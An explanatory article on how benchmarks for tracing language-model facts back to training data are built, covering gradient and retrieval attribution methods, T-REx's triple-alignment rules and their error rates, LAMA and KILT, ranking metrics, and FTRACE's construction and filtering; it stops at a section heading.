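# How fact-tracing benchmarks are built from knowledge-base triples and injected facts

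## What is fact tracing, and what would count as a correct answer?

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training texts that taught a language model a particular fact. A language model learns by predicting words across a very large collection of text, and it picks up facts along the way. For example, a model asked which country Carleton College is in will usually answer "USA", and fact tracing aims to identify the texts that led it to that answer. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), because it is often hard to tell where a model learned a claim it makes and whether the claim is true.

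A benchmark for this task needs a set of facts, a set of training texts, and an answer key that marks the right texts for each fact. The answer key is the difficult part. Suppose that the training data contained these five sentences (all made up for illustration):

- "Carleton College is a liberal arts college in Northfield, Minnesota, United States." This states the fact outright.
- "Northfield College was then one of the newest schools in the States." This states it too, under an older name for the college and a casual name for the country.
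- "Carleton College stands in Northfield, Minnesota." The country is missing, but anyone who knows where Minnesota is can supply it, and perhaps a model can as well.
- "Grinnell College is in the USA." Carleton is missing, yet a model that reads many such sentences may come to guess "USA" for any American-sounding college.
- "Carleton University is in Ottawa, Canada." This is about a different institution with a similar name.

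Most people would accept the sentence that names both Carleton College and the United States. The Minnesota and Grinnell sentences are harder to judge, because it depends on whether the answer key is meant to list texts that state the fact or texts that influenced the model.

### Triples, identifiers and aliases

Most answer keys start from a knowledge base, a database of facts in a fixed form that a program can read. The usual example is Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit. It stores each fact as a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. *The structure of Wikidata*, a tutorial for people who query the database, uses the first Star Wars film as an example. The triple for its director is (Star Wars Episode IV: A New Hope, director, George Lucas), which the database stores as three identifiers: Q17738 for the film, P57 for "director" and Q38222 for Lucas. The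 object can also be a plain value, such as the film's running time of 121 minutes.

Wikidata identifies entities by number because names are unreliable. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Glossary* separates an entity's label, its main name in a given language, from its aliases, the other names people use for it. Item Q2, for example, has the label "Earth" and aliases that include "Tellus" and "Blue Planet". An entity can have many aliases. NYU Abu Dhabi's *United States of America (Q18)*, a record in a separate database with its own numbering, lists 23 other names for the country, from "U.S." to "Merica". Different entities can also share a label, as the many places called "Cambridge" do. An identifier specifies which entity a triple is about, but ordinary sentences don't contain identifiers, so anyone matching triples to text has to use names.

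In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used facts such as the triple (Carleton College, country, USA) to test an attribution method called TrackStar. They wrote a sentence template by hand for each of 97 relation types. The template for "country" turns this triple into the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", which the model should complete with "USA" or any listed alias. The prompt and its answer together form the query. An attribution method takes a query and ranks a pool of training texts by its estimate of how likely each text is to be a source.

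### How attribution methods rank texts

Gradient-based methods work from the mathematics of training. Write L(z) for the model's loss on a text z, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient ∇L(z) has one entry for each of the model's parameters, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. A training step on z moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction opposite to the gradient. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on a query q by η times the following quantity:

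score(z, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

This score is the dot product of the two gradients, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that a training step on z would also make the model better at the query. TracIn, an early method of this kind, adds up these scores over several versions of the model saved during training.

The plain dot product has a known weakness. A text with an unusually large gradient gets a large score against almost any query, whatever it is about. The common remedy is to divide by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

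score(z, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z) / (‖∇L(q)‖ ‖∇L(z)‖)

Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, put a correction between the two gradients. Up to sign, the score is ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for curvature, because the same push moves the parameters further in a direction where the loss curves gently than in one where it curves sharply. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, which is impractical when p is in the billions, so methods such as TRAK, EK-FAC and TrackStar use approximations that need less computation.

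Embedding methods use a network's internal activations instead of gradients. They run each text through the network, record the activations as a list of numbers, and rank texts by the cosine similarity between each text's list and the query's. Akyürek and colleagues took activations from the model under study and averaged them over word positions. They concede that this approach has less theoretical support than gradient methods. Other researchers use a separate network built for search, so their rankings contain no information about the model under study.

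The same is true of word search. BM25, the standard formula, scores a text by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the text's length. In the version that Akyürek and colleagues used, a word that occurs in N_t of the N texts gets a weight of log((N+1)/N_t). If "Carleton" appeared in 50 of a million texts and "college" in 20,000, their weights would be about 9.9 and 3.9. BM25 returns the same ranking for every model, including one that was never trained on the texts.

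### Why nobody can look up the true source

Training does not record which text a model learned each fact from. Each training step slightly changes a large share of the parameters, and the finished model holds only the sum of these changes. Chang and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 365 million passages, using each passage twice.

In principle, a direct test of whether a text taught a model a fact is to delete the text, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether it still gives the same answer. Chang and colleagues rule this out for full pretraining because of the cost, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, say much the same of large models in general. Even if retraining were affordable, the test could mislead. If dozens of texts state that Carleton College is in the USA, deleting any one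 of them will probably change nothing, since the model can learn the fact from the rest, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them taught it.

Access to the complete training data is not enough to establish which documents caused a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train an openly published model and shows where phrases in the model's output occur word for word. When the model generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open training documents that contain the same phrase. However, Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as a cause of the output.

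Benchmark builders therefore rely on two substitutes for the true source. One is to treat every text that states the fact as a source. FTRACE, the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, does this for real facts using T-REx, a 2018 dataset that pairs Wikipedia sentences with triples.

The other substitute is to plant the fact. Researchers pick or invent a fact the model does not know, train the model on texts that state it, and check that the model has learned it. Akyürek and colleagues call this "novel fact injection". In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) planted 3,537 encyclopedia articles about nonexistent people, places and things for a benchmark called FakeWiki. Yu and colleagues planted made-up functions and sorting rules for theirs, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark or CATT. If a fact is invented, the model almost certainly learned it from the planted texts, but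 it can still be unclear which ones. Some CATT models were trained on 50 documents for each fact, and the answer key marks all 50 alike, even if the model learned the fact mostly from a few.

### Stating a fact and changing a model

A text can state a fact, change the model, or do both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines these two properties formally. A source is corroborative if its content supports the statement, regardless of which model made it. A source is contributive if it affected this particular model, judged by comparing the model with one trained on the same data minus that source.

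Each property comes in several strengths. For support, Worledge and colleagues list exact match, paraphrase and entailment. Exact match requires only that the answer appear word for word in the source. By that test, "Grinnell College is in the USA" supports the answer "USA" to a question about Carleton College, but a sentence that places Carleton in the "United States" does not. A paraphrase test would reverse both results. Entailment requires that the statement follow logically from the source. Whether "Carleton College stands in Northfield, Minnesota" passes depends on whether the judge may use outside knowledge about Minnesota, and Worledge and colleagues note that the usual procedures forbid it.

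We can measure a source's contribution by comparing the model's losses or its answers with and without that source in the training data. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, but might give "3,475,000 meters" if trained without the source. Its loss on the original wording may change a good deal, but the answer means the same, so the source did not contribute by the standard of meaning. The source would count if the answer changed to "At least 3,000 kilometers", because the original claim does not follow from that answer. Gradient-based methods estimate changes in loss, so they can give a high score to a text that affected only the wording.

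A text may influence a model's answer without stating the fact. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The text that TrackStar ranked first was about Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California, and does not say where Shumye died. Chang and colleagues think that a model that has no information about a person relies on associations between names and nationalities, so this text may still have influenced the answer. Conversely, a text can state a fact in full but have little effect on a model that already predicts the fact with confidence.

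The terminology is confusing. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding texts that state the fact and "influence" for finding texts that change the model, but "training data attribution" is the general name for methods that aim to find influence. FTRACE also mixes the two goals. Akyürek and colleagues set out to find the examples that caused a model's prediction, but their answer key for real facts lists the sentences that express the fact. Worledge and colleagues accordingly describe FTRACE as using contributive methods to search for corroborative sources. Li and colleagues limit their own benchmark to the question of which document supports the response, and treat influence on training as a separate, complementary question.

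### Scoring a ranking

The texts that the answer key marks for a query are its labelled supports, and a score measures how near the top a method ranks them. Suppose the pool for the Carleton query holds ten texts, four of them labelled supports, and a method puts those four at ranks 2, 5, 7 and 9.

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first labelled support, here 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over all queries:

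MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank_q

where |Q| is the number of queries and rank_q is the rank of the first labelled support for query q. If a second query had a labelled support at rank 1, the MRR over the two would be (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Only the first support matters. The Carleton ranking would get the same 0.5 if the other three supports came last.

Recall@k is computed from the top k texts as a group, but researchers use the name for different quantities. Although the usual cutoff is k = 10, the pool here has only ten texts, so k = 5 shows the difference better.

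| What the score counts | Who uses it | The Carleton ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labelled supports that are in the top k | Akyürek and colleagues (FTRACE) | 2 of 4 in the top 5 | 0.50 |
| Share of queries with at least one labelled support in the top k | Chang and colleagues (TrackStar), Li and colleagues (FakeWiki) | At least one in the top 5 | 1.00 |
| Share of the N labelled supports that are in the top N | Yu and colleagues (CATT) | 1 of 4 in the top 4 | 0.25 |

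Akyürek and colleagues do not state how they define Recall@10, but their results strongly suggest that it is the share of all of a query's labelled supports that appear in the top ten. In their test with invented facts, 99.5% of the texts that TracIn ranked in the top ten were labelled supports, yet its Recall@10 was only about 8%. This is possible if each query has far more than ten supports. TracIn's MRR there was 100%, so every query had a labelled support in first place, and Recall@10 as Chang and colleagues define it would have been 100%.

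The number of labelled supports per query therefore greatly affects comparisons between papers. If the score is the share of all supports found in the top k, a perfect method can reach only 20% at k = 10 when a query has 50 supports. If one hit is enough, extra supports make the test easier. A perfect method can reach 100% on the CATT score with any number of supports, but only by ranking all of them above everything else. The cutoff also varies. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models, includes a test on part of FTRACE with ten supporting texts per fact and reports Recall@50, so a method can score 100% even with 40 wrong texts in its top 50.

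## How does T-REx match triples to Wikipedia sentences?

For real facts, FTRACE takes its labelled supports from T-REx, as do Chang and colleagues when they test TrackStar on Wikipedia sentences. T-REx contains more than 11 million pairs of triples and sentences. A program matched them using distant supervision, a shortcut that researchers developed for a different purpose, and people checked only a small sample of the pairs.

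### Distant supervision

To train a program to extract facts from text, researchers need sentences with the facts already marked, and marking them by hand is slow. Google-RE, a hand-aligned dataset, has 60,000 Wikipedia sentences but covers only five relations. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) instead takes its labels from Freebase, a public knowledge base similar to Wikidata. The method looks for Wikipedia sentences that name both entities in a Freebase triple and labels them with the triple's relation. For example, if Freebase contains the triple (Virginia, contains, Richmond), every sentence that names both Virginia and Richmond becomes a training example for "contains".

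Mintz and colleagues worded their assumption cautiously: a sentence that names both entities "might express that relation". In practice the "might" disappears. As Smirnova explains in a survey of the method, the program labels a sentence as an instance of the relation whenever the knowledge base has a matching triple. In set notation, let K be the knowledge base and E_i the set of entities named in sentence s_i. Distant supervision then produces these alignments:

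A = {(s_i, (x, r, y)) : (x, r, y) ∈ K, x ∈ E_i, y ∈ E_i}

Here x is the subject, r the relation and y the object. The sentence has to contain x and y, but r only has to be in the knowledge base, so a sentence can match the triple without expressing r.

This rule can match a sentence to a relation that the sentence doesn't express. Freebase might also contain (France, contains, Nantes), and Mintz and colleagues give the example "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", which names both places without stating that one is in the other. Another problem is that several relations can connect the same two entities. The phrase "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan" could mean that Spielberg directed, wrote or produced the film. If the knowledge base lists him as both director and producer, the rule assigns the sentence to both relations.

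These errors did limited damage in the original application. Mintz and colleagues had 1.8 million triples and 1.2 million Wikipedia articles, and they pooled the evidence from all the sentences that named a given pair of entities. They trained a classifier to learn which word patterns were reliable, so one stray sentence about the Edict of Nantes had little effect. Still, about a third of the 10,000 facts their system extracted were wrong.

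This averaging does not happen in an answer key. If the Edict sentence is labelled as support for (France, contains, Nantes), an attribution method gets credit for ranking it highly.

### From Wikipedia abstract to tagged sentence

Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) built *T-REx*, a large dataset, to train programs that extract facts from text or write text from facts, not to trace facts to training data. They match triples to Wikipedia sentences with a program that works in six steps.

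1. It reads English passages from DBpedia Abstracts, a collection of 4.6 million introductions to Wikipedia articles. It splits each passage into sentences and words and records where each one starts and ends.
2. DBpedia Spotlight, an entity linker, finds names in the passage and picks an identifier for each. If it works correctly, "USA" and "United States" get the same identifier.
3. SUTime, a date tagger, finds expressions such as "7 January 1984" and converts them to the standard format that knowledge bases use.
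4. A predicate linker looks for the names of relations ("predicate" is another word for relation). It compares the words in the passage with each relation's label and aliases, so that "bordered by" matches the relation "shares border with".
5. A coreference tool, Stanford CoreNLP, works out what the pronouns refer to. Elsahar and colleagues added a rule of their own that uses the knowledge base to find which pronouns suit each entity, based on properties such as gender. A pronoun that suits the main subject of the article then counts as a mention of that subject.
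6. A triple aligner compares the tagged sentences with 144 million Wikidata triples and outputs the matches.

A mistake in an early step carries over to later ones. In the sample record for the Andorra article on T-REx's project page, *A Large Scale Alignment of Natural Language with Knowledge Base Triples*, the recorded positions mark "Created under a charter in A.D." as the article's second sentence. The program evidently treated the full stop in "A.D." as the end of the sentence, so any entity in the rest of that sentence would end up in a different E_i.

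### Three rules for aligning triples

Elsahar and colleagues wrote three versions of the aligner, each with its own rule for deciding when a sentence states a triple (x, r, y). All three require the triple to be in Wikidata.

**AllEnt** ("all entities") is distant supervision with pronouns added. If C_i is the set of entities that the pronouns in sentence s_i refer to, the rule is:

x ∈ E_i ∪ C_i and y ∈ E_i ∪ C_i

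**NoSub** ("no subject") drops the requirement that the sentence name both entities. The introduction to a Wikipedia article often names its subject once and afterwards uses "he" or "the town", which entity linkers tend to miss. NoSub therefore treats every sentence as being about the article's main entity, m, and looks only for the other half of the triple:

(x = m and y ∈ E_i) or (y = m and x ∈ E_i)

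The price is that NoSub does not find where in the sentence the main entity appears, if it appears at all.

**SPO** ("subject, predicate, object") also requires the sentence to name the relation. If P_i is the set of relations that the predicate linker found in s_i, the rule is:

x ∈ E_i, r ∈ P_i and y ∈ E_i

Elsahar and colleagues compare the three aligners on a short paragraph about David Bowie. The first sentence describes Bowie as an English singer who later "worked as" an actor. The second gives his birthplace as Brixton, London, and names his parents as Margaret Mary and Haywood Stenton. The predicate linker detects the phrases "worked as", "born in", "mother" and "father". The table shows which of nine triples each aligner extracts.

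| Triple | Does the paragraph state it? | NoSub | AllEnt | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Bowie, nationality, England) | Yes | Extracted | Extracted | – |
| (Bowie, occupation, singer) | Yes | Extracted | Extracted | – |
| (Bowie, occupation, actor) | Yes | Extracted | Extracted | Extracted |
| (Bowie, birthplace, Brixton) | Yes | Extracted | Extracted | – |
| (Brixton, region, London) | Yes | – | Extracted | – |
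| (Bowie, child of, Margaret Mary) | Yes | Extracted | Extracted | Extracted |
| (Bowie, child of, Haywood Stenton) | Yes | Extracted | Extracted | Extracted |
| (Margaret Mary, divorce, Haywood Stenton) | No | – | Extracted | – |
| (Margaret Mary, place of death, London) | No | – | Extracted | – |

AllEnt finds all seven triples that the paragraph states, but it also extracts two that the paragraph doesn't state. The second sentence names both parents, so if the knowledge base records a divorce between them, AllEnt matches that triple to the sentence. AllEnt also wrongly extracts a place of death from the mention of London, which appears only as part of Bowie's birthplace.

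NoSub avoids both mistakes because neither triple includes Bowie. It also misses the fact that Brixton is in London, because that triple doesn't include him either. SPO makes no mistakes either, but it finds only three of the seven.

The SPO column does not quite match the SPO rule. Read literally, the rule should also accept (Bowie, occupation, singer), because the first sentence contains both entities and a phrase for "occupation". It should reject every triple from the second sentence, because Bowie appears there only as "He" and the rule leaves out pronouns. The example is probably a simplified illustration, and the program may differ from the printed formula.

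### Size and accuracy

The three aligners produced very different amounts of data. Elsahar and colleagues measured the aligners' accuracy by having online workers check a sample of 2,600 alignments from 700 abstracts.

| | AllEnt | NoSub | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignments | 11.1 million | 5.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Abstracts with an alignment | 3.09 million | 2.85 million | 0.79 million |
| Different relations | 633 | 642 | 336 |
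| Accuracy in the sample | 0.88 | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.854 | 0.962 | 0.926 |

Elsahar and colleagues report 11 million alignments and 97.8% accuracy for T-REx, but these figures come from different alignment methods. AllEnt produced the 11 million alignments and was right 88% of the time. NoSub reached 97.8% accuracy but produced fewer than half as many alignments. If the sample used to measure accuracy is representative, about 1.3 million of the AllEnt alignments are wrong.

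The two figures are easy to confuse. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues warn that the alignment can be noisy, then quote 97.8% as the accuracy of "the alignment technique" without mentioning that T-REx used three techniques.

The lower figure is probably the relevant one for fact tracing, because much of FTRACE likely comes from AllEnt. Akyürek and colleagues hide either the subject or the object of a triple in each training sentence, so they need the positions of both, and NoSub does not give the subject's position. Their training sentences also cover 488 relations, too many to come from SPO alone. Chang and colleagues give the size of the original T-REx as 11.1 million facts, which is the AllEnt total. Neither group names the aligner it used.

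### What the annotators checked

At least five annotators judged each alignment, and the majority decided. Elsahar and colleagues had labelled 100 documents themselves to use as test questions. One in four questions that each annotator saw was a test question, and the team disqualified anyone who scored below 80% on them.

They measured agreement with this formula:

I = 1 − (1/N) Σ |f_i/a_i − t_i|

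N is the number of alignments, a_i is the number of people who judged alignment i, and f_i is the number of them who accepted it. The majority verdict t_i is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. An alignment that three out of five people accept adds |0.6 − 1| = 0.4 to the sum. The value of I cannot fall below 0.5 because at least half of the annotators always agree with the majority, so AllEnt's 0.854 is less impressive than it looks.

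The more serious limitation for fact tracing is that Elsahar and colleagues asked annotators whether the *document* explicitly mentions the triple, whereas a tracing benchmark requires labels showing whether a particular *sentence* states it. In the sample record for Andorra on the T-REx project page, NoSub aligned the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) with the first sentence of the article. That sentence contains the word "Catalan" only to introduce the country's Catalan name, "Principat d'Andorra", and the official language comes up several sentences later. An annotator who read the whole passage would rightly accept the triple, yet the first sentence would be wrongly labelled as supporting it. Accuracy by sentence can therefore be no higher than accuracy by document, and nobody has measured how much lower it is in T-REx.

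Hady Elsahar posted a file of the raw votes (hadyelsahar, 2018). For some triples, the voting worked as intended. One passage describes the economist Richard Tol as a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. AllEnt extracted two triples from this, that Tol works at the university and that he studied there. Only two of five annotators accepted the second, so it counts as an error.

Other verdicts are doubtful:

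- Elsahar and colleagues explain in their paper that "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" does not state that Dublin is the capital. But three of five annotators accepted that East Berlin was the capital of East Germany on the basis of a passage about an actor born in "East Berlin, East Germany".
- Three of five accepted that the architect Giuseppe Terragni died in Como. The passage mentions Como only as the location of one of his buildings. This alignment came from NoSub, and by majority vote it counts as correct.
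- All five accepted that "Dean" is an American citizen, from a sentence about the speedway rider Ronnie Dean Correy. The entity linker probably mistook Correy's middle name for some other American called Dean. The file lists entities by name, and if the annotators also saw only names, they had no way to notice.
- All five accepted that the soldier Hugh Rowlands received the "Victoria Cross", but only two of five accepted that he received the "VC", which is the same medal. This time the error makes an aligner look worse than it is.

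These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the crowd was wrong. But they suggest that a two-percentage-point gap between NoSub and SPO may not mean much.

### Why accuracy depends on the relation

The overall figures hide large differences between relations. Elsahar and colleagues report accuracy separately for ten common ones, including these:

| Relation | AllEnt | NoSub | SPO | Agreement |
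|---|---|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.967 |
| member of sports team | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.97 |
| country of citizenship | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.923 |
| educated at | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.916 |
| spouse | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.916 |
| capital | 0.4 | not given | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| shares border with | 0.14 | not given | 1.0 | 0.685 |

AllEnt is less accurate for relations whose two entities are often mentioned together for some other reason. The introduction to an article about a footballer rarely names a club the player didn't belong to, and a person and a date of birth are even less likely to appear together for a reason other than the person being born on that date.

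AllEnt can match a triple about two neighbouring countries to a sentence that doesn't mention their border. For example, it would extract the triple for France sharing a border with Spain from "The band toured France and Spain in 1975" (a made-up sentence), because Wikidata has that triple and the sentence names both countries. The same would happen with a sentence about a war, a trade deal or a football match between them. Capitals have a similar problem because writers often add the country after a city's name, as in "Dublin, Ireland". The problem is less common with spouses, but a sentence can still name a married couple as co-stars or as someone else's parents.

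SPO scores 1.0 on both capitals and borders because it requires a sentence to contain words that name the relation. In the Andorra article, it aligns (Andorra, shares border with, Spain) with a sentence that contains "bordered by Spain". SPO is precise, but it found only about a ninth as many alignments as AllEnt because it misses the many sentences that state a fact without using any of the listed names for the relation.

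Elsahar and colleagues do not explain why NoSub's entries for capitals and borders are blank, but the sample probably had few or no NoSub alignments for them. If so, part of NoSub's lead over AllEnt comes from leaving out the two hardest relations in the table. This cannot be the whole explanation, because NoSub also does better on spouses and education.

Elsahar and colleagues do not report how many alignments each score is based on. A score of 0.14 could mean one correct alignment out of seven, so the exact values for rare relations deserve little weight. The large gap between sports teams and borders is still expected, given how the rule works.

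### LAMA and KILT

Tracing benchmarks rarely use T-REx on its own, because it has no questions for a language model to answer. Akyürek and colleagues took their questions from LAMA, a test of factual knowledge that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues published in 2019. LAMA draws on several sources, but later researchers mostly used the part based on T-REx, according to *BEAR* (2024), which presents a successor to LAMA.

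To build that part, Petroni and colleagues chose 41 relations and sampled at most 1,000 facts for each, 34,039 in total. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, with a slot for the subject and a gap for the object. The template for "place of death" gives "Adolphe Adam died in ____", and a model passes if "Paris" is its top choice for the gap. For some relations, they found other templates that worked better or worse with a given model, so they regard the scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

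Every answer also had to be a single token from a vocabulary of about 21,000 that all the models shared. This made the models easier to compare but excluded any fact whose answer is "United States", which takes two tokens.

LAMA's scoring does not accept aliases. The model BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and "Labor" fifth for Gordon Scholes's political party, which counts as a mistake because the expected answer was "Labor". The scoring also marks BERT-large wrong for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" instead of "dog".

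LAMA includes "capital" and "shares border with", the two relations on which AllEnt does worst. FTRACE's queries presumably include them too, since they cover 41 relations, the same number as LAMA. If AllEnt supplied the labels, most of the labelled supports for a question about borders may not state the border.

KILT, a later collection of eleven datasets, deals with the problem of aliases. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, converted all eleven to a common format and linked them to a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019. They made four main changes to T-REx:

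- They dropped facts with more than 20 supporting sentences.
- They dropped relations with fewer than 1,000 facts.
- They merged facts with the same subject and relation, so that a question about France's neighbours has several correct answers.
- They accepted every alias of the object as a correct answer.

The resulting dataset has 2.3 million facts in 113 relations, with an average of 5.3 accepted answers per question. A model that answers "United States" where the triple has "USA" now counts as correct. The limit of 20 sentences removes the facts that Wikipedia repeats most often, so the facts in KILT tend to be less common.

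KILT cleans up T-REx's answers but does not check its alignments. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues paid people to judge whether passages supported the answers in two of KILT's eleven datasets, but not in T-REx. For T-REx, they relied on distant supervision and accepted its sentences as evidence.

Chang and colleagues started from KILT because they wanted its aliases, but it lacked the Wikidata identifiers and the original sentences from the abstracts. They got these by matching KILT's facts back to T-REx by name, keeping only those that matched unambiguously. They also discarded aliases shorter than three characters, such as "US" and "UK", and removed some ambiguous facts and relations. This left 1.2 million triples with an average of 2.5 labelled supports each. The sentences are still the ones the T-REx program chose, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels contain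 some noise.

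## How does an alignment become a test of attribution methods?

T-REx pairs sentences with triples. To test an attribution method, researchers also need a model, its training texts, and questions it can answer. FTRACE-TREx, the half of FTRACE that uses real facts, supplies all three. Akyürek and colleagues turned T-REx sentences into fill-in-the-blank exercises, trained a model on them, and took their questions from LAMA. A method scores well if it finds the sentences that state each answer.

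### From a triple to training examples and a question

The training examples have gaps because the model, Google's 580-million-parameter mT5-base, learned language by filling gaps in text. For each triple that T-REx aligns with a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues made two examples, one that hides the subject and one that hides the object. The model learns to supply the missing words from the rest of the sentence. Both examples are labelled as supporting the triple.

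The preprint of their paper, *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), includes a case that we can follow from triple to score. The triple is (Mishal Husain, employer, BBC), and T-REx aligns it with a sentence about *Star Spell*, a television spelling contest. Shortened, the two examples look like this:

| Hidden entity | What the model reads | What it should produce |
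|---|---|---|
| Object | "the ____ broadcast a full series of Star Spell … Mishal Husain took over" | BBC |
| Subject | "the BBC broadcast a full series of Star Spell … ____ took over" | Mishal Husain |

LAMA's template for this relation gives the query "Mishal Husain works for ____", with "BBC" as the answer. Akyürek and colleagues write that a query can hide either entity, but in practice the queries seem to hide only the object, because LAMA's templates leave nothing else blank and the dataset has exactly one query per fact.

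The answer key comes from matching triples. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"*, the query "Paul Ehrlich used to work in ____" has the codes Q57089 for Ehrlich, P937 for the relation and Q1794 for Frankfurt, the answer. Any training example that lists the same three codes is a labelled support for the query, whichever alias its sentence uses.

T-REx's mistakes also carry over. The card's sample training example is a sentence from the article on Austroasiatic languages. The sentence says the name derives from the Latin for "south" and "Asia", hence "____", and the missing words are "South Asia". The record lists two triples for this example, that South Asia is part of Asia and that its continent is Asia, but the sentence only explains the origin of a word and states neither triple.

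This alignment almost certainly comes from AllEnt. Neither triple includes the language family, which is the article's main entity, so the alignment can't come from NoSub. It can't come from SPO either, because no words in the sentence name the relations. One record can't show how common such errors are, but it confirms that AllEnt's alignments are in the dataset.

### From scores to a rank

An attribution method scores each masked example for the query. Many sentences state several facts, so it is unclear which examples belong in the answer key. Suppose T-REx also aligns the *Star Spell* sentence with a triple about its presenter, Eamonn Holmes. The example that hides Holmes's name still contains "BBC" and "Mishal Husain", so a model could learn Husain's employer from it, even though Akyürek and colleagues made it for a different fact.

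They avoid the problem by ranking whole sentences. A sentence gets the highest score that any of its masked examples receives:

score(s, q) = max score(m, q), over all m in M(s)

Here s is the sentence, q is the query, and M(s) is the set of masked examples made from s, including those made for other facts.

Scoring each sentence by its highest-scoring masking can change the result considerably. In a made-up example, a method gives scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 to three maskings of an irrelevant sentence, and 0.60 and 0.30 to the two maskings of the *Star Spell* sentence, which is the labelled support. If we rank the maskings separately, the first one from the *Star Spell* sentence comes fourth, so the reciprocal rank is 1/4. If we rank sentences, the irrelevant one scores 0.80 and the *Star Spell* one scores 0.60, so the support comes second and the reciprocal rank is 1/2. This rule also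 gives a sentence with many entities more chances to get a high score.

In the real case, Akyürek and colleagues list the top three results for each of TracIn, embeddings and BM25. All three methods rank the *Star Spell* sentence first, so each gets a reciprocal rank of 1. The second result in BM25's list is the same sentence with Husain's name hidden. This is expected because BM25 searches hidden words as well as visible ones, and the two versions contain the same words.

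The remaining results are wrong in different ways, but these mistakes don't affect the MRR. TracIn's second result is a sentence about the Pakistani physicist Tasneem Zehra Husain. The embedding method's second result is about *The Vicar of Dibley*, a BBC sitcom, and BM25's third is about a different person who works for the BBC.

To save computing time, each method ranks only the labelled supports and about 300 other examples. This makes the scores higher than they would be if the method searched the full dataset.

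### How large is the benchmark?

The published paper and its preprint give conflicting totals:

| Quantity | Best figure | Other figures in print |
|---|---|---|
| Masked training examples | 1,560,453 | 1 million |
| Queries | 31,479 | 27,000 |
| Sentences | about 484,000 | 448,000 and 552,000 |
| Facts per training example | 8.28 | three |

The dataset card confirms the first two of the best figures, and Yu and colleagues report 484,408 sentences in their rerun of the benchmark. The figure of 448,000 is probably 484,000 with two digits swapped, and 552,000 is the number of distinct facts in the training examples. The two figures for facts per example remain unexplained.

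Each query has 83 labelled supports on average, counting different maskings of the same sentence separately. If each supporting sentence contributes two maskings, that is about 40 sentences.

The queries have only 2,266 distinct answers, so each is the answer to about 14 queries on average. A method can therefore find many texts that contain the right answer but are about the wrong subject.

### Keeping only facts learned in fine-tuning

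So far, the answer key only lists sentences that state a fact. To treat them as the model's source, we need a reason to think the model learned the fact from them. This is doubtful for mT5, because its pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, where the T-REx sentences come from. Before any training on the benchmark's examples, mT5 had the right answer among its top three for 24.3% of the queries. Further training on those examples (fine-tuning) raised its accuracy to 47.42%.

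Akyürek and colleagues therefore test attribution methods on the queries that meet two conditions:

- Before fine-tuning, the right answer is not among the model's top three outputs. They find these outputs by beam search, a procedure that builds several answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.
- After fine-tuning, the right answer is the model's first choice.

The conditions remove facts that the model could already recall before fine-tuning and facts that it still could not recall afterward. They also remove facts whose answer ranked second before fine-tuning, since the model could arguably already partly recall them.

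A fact can pass this filter even if the model did not learn it from its labelled supports. The preprint argues that chance cannot explain a 23-point rise in accuracy. That is fair for the facts as a group, but individual answers can still change for other reasons.

The rerun by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of how unstable the answers are. They used mT5-small (300 million parameters) and a looser filter that compares only the model's first choice before and after. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 33.7%, and 8,437 queries passed the filter. These figures imply that, of the roughly 3,400 queries the model answered correctly at the start, it later answered about 1,200 incorrectly.

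Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the same pretrained model eight more times on the full data, changing only the random seed. They tested these models on 50 facts that had passed the filter and that the first model had already answered correctly halfway through its training. On average, the new models answered 86% of them correctly, so even among these fairly stable facts, changing the seed made a model miss about one in seven.

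The 50 facts had 11,522 labelled supports, or about 230 each, compared with 83 for the average query. A few very common facts could account for the difference, or the filter may favour facts that Wikipedia repeats often.

### What counts as knowing a fact?

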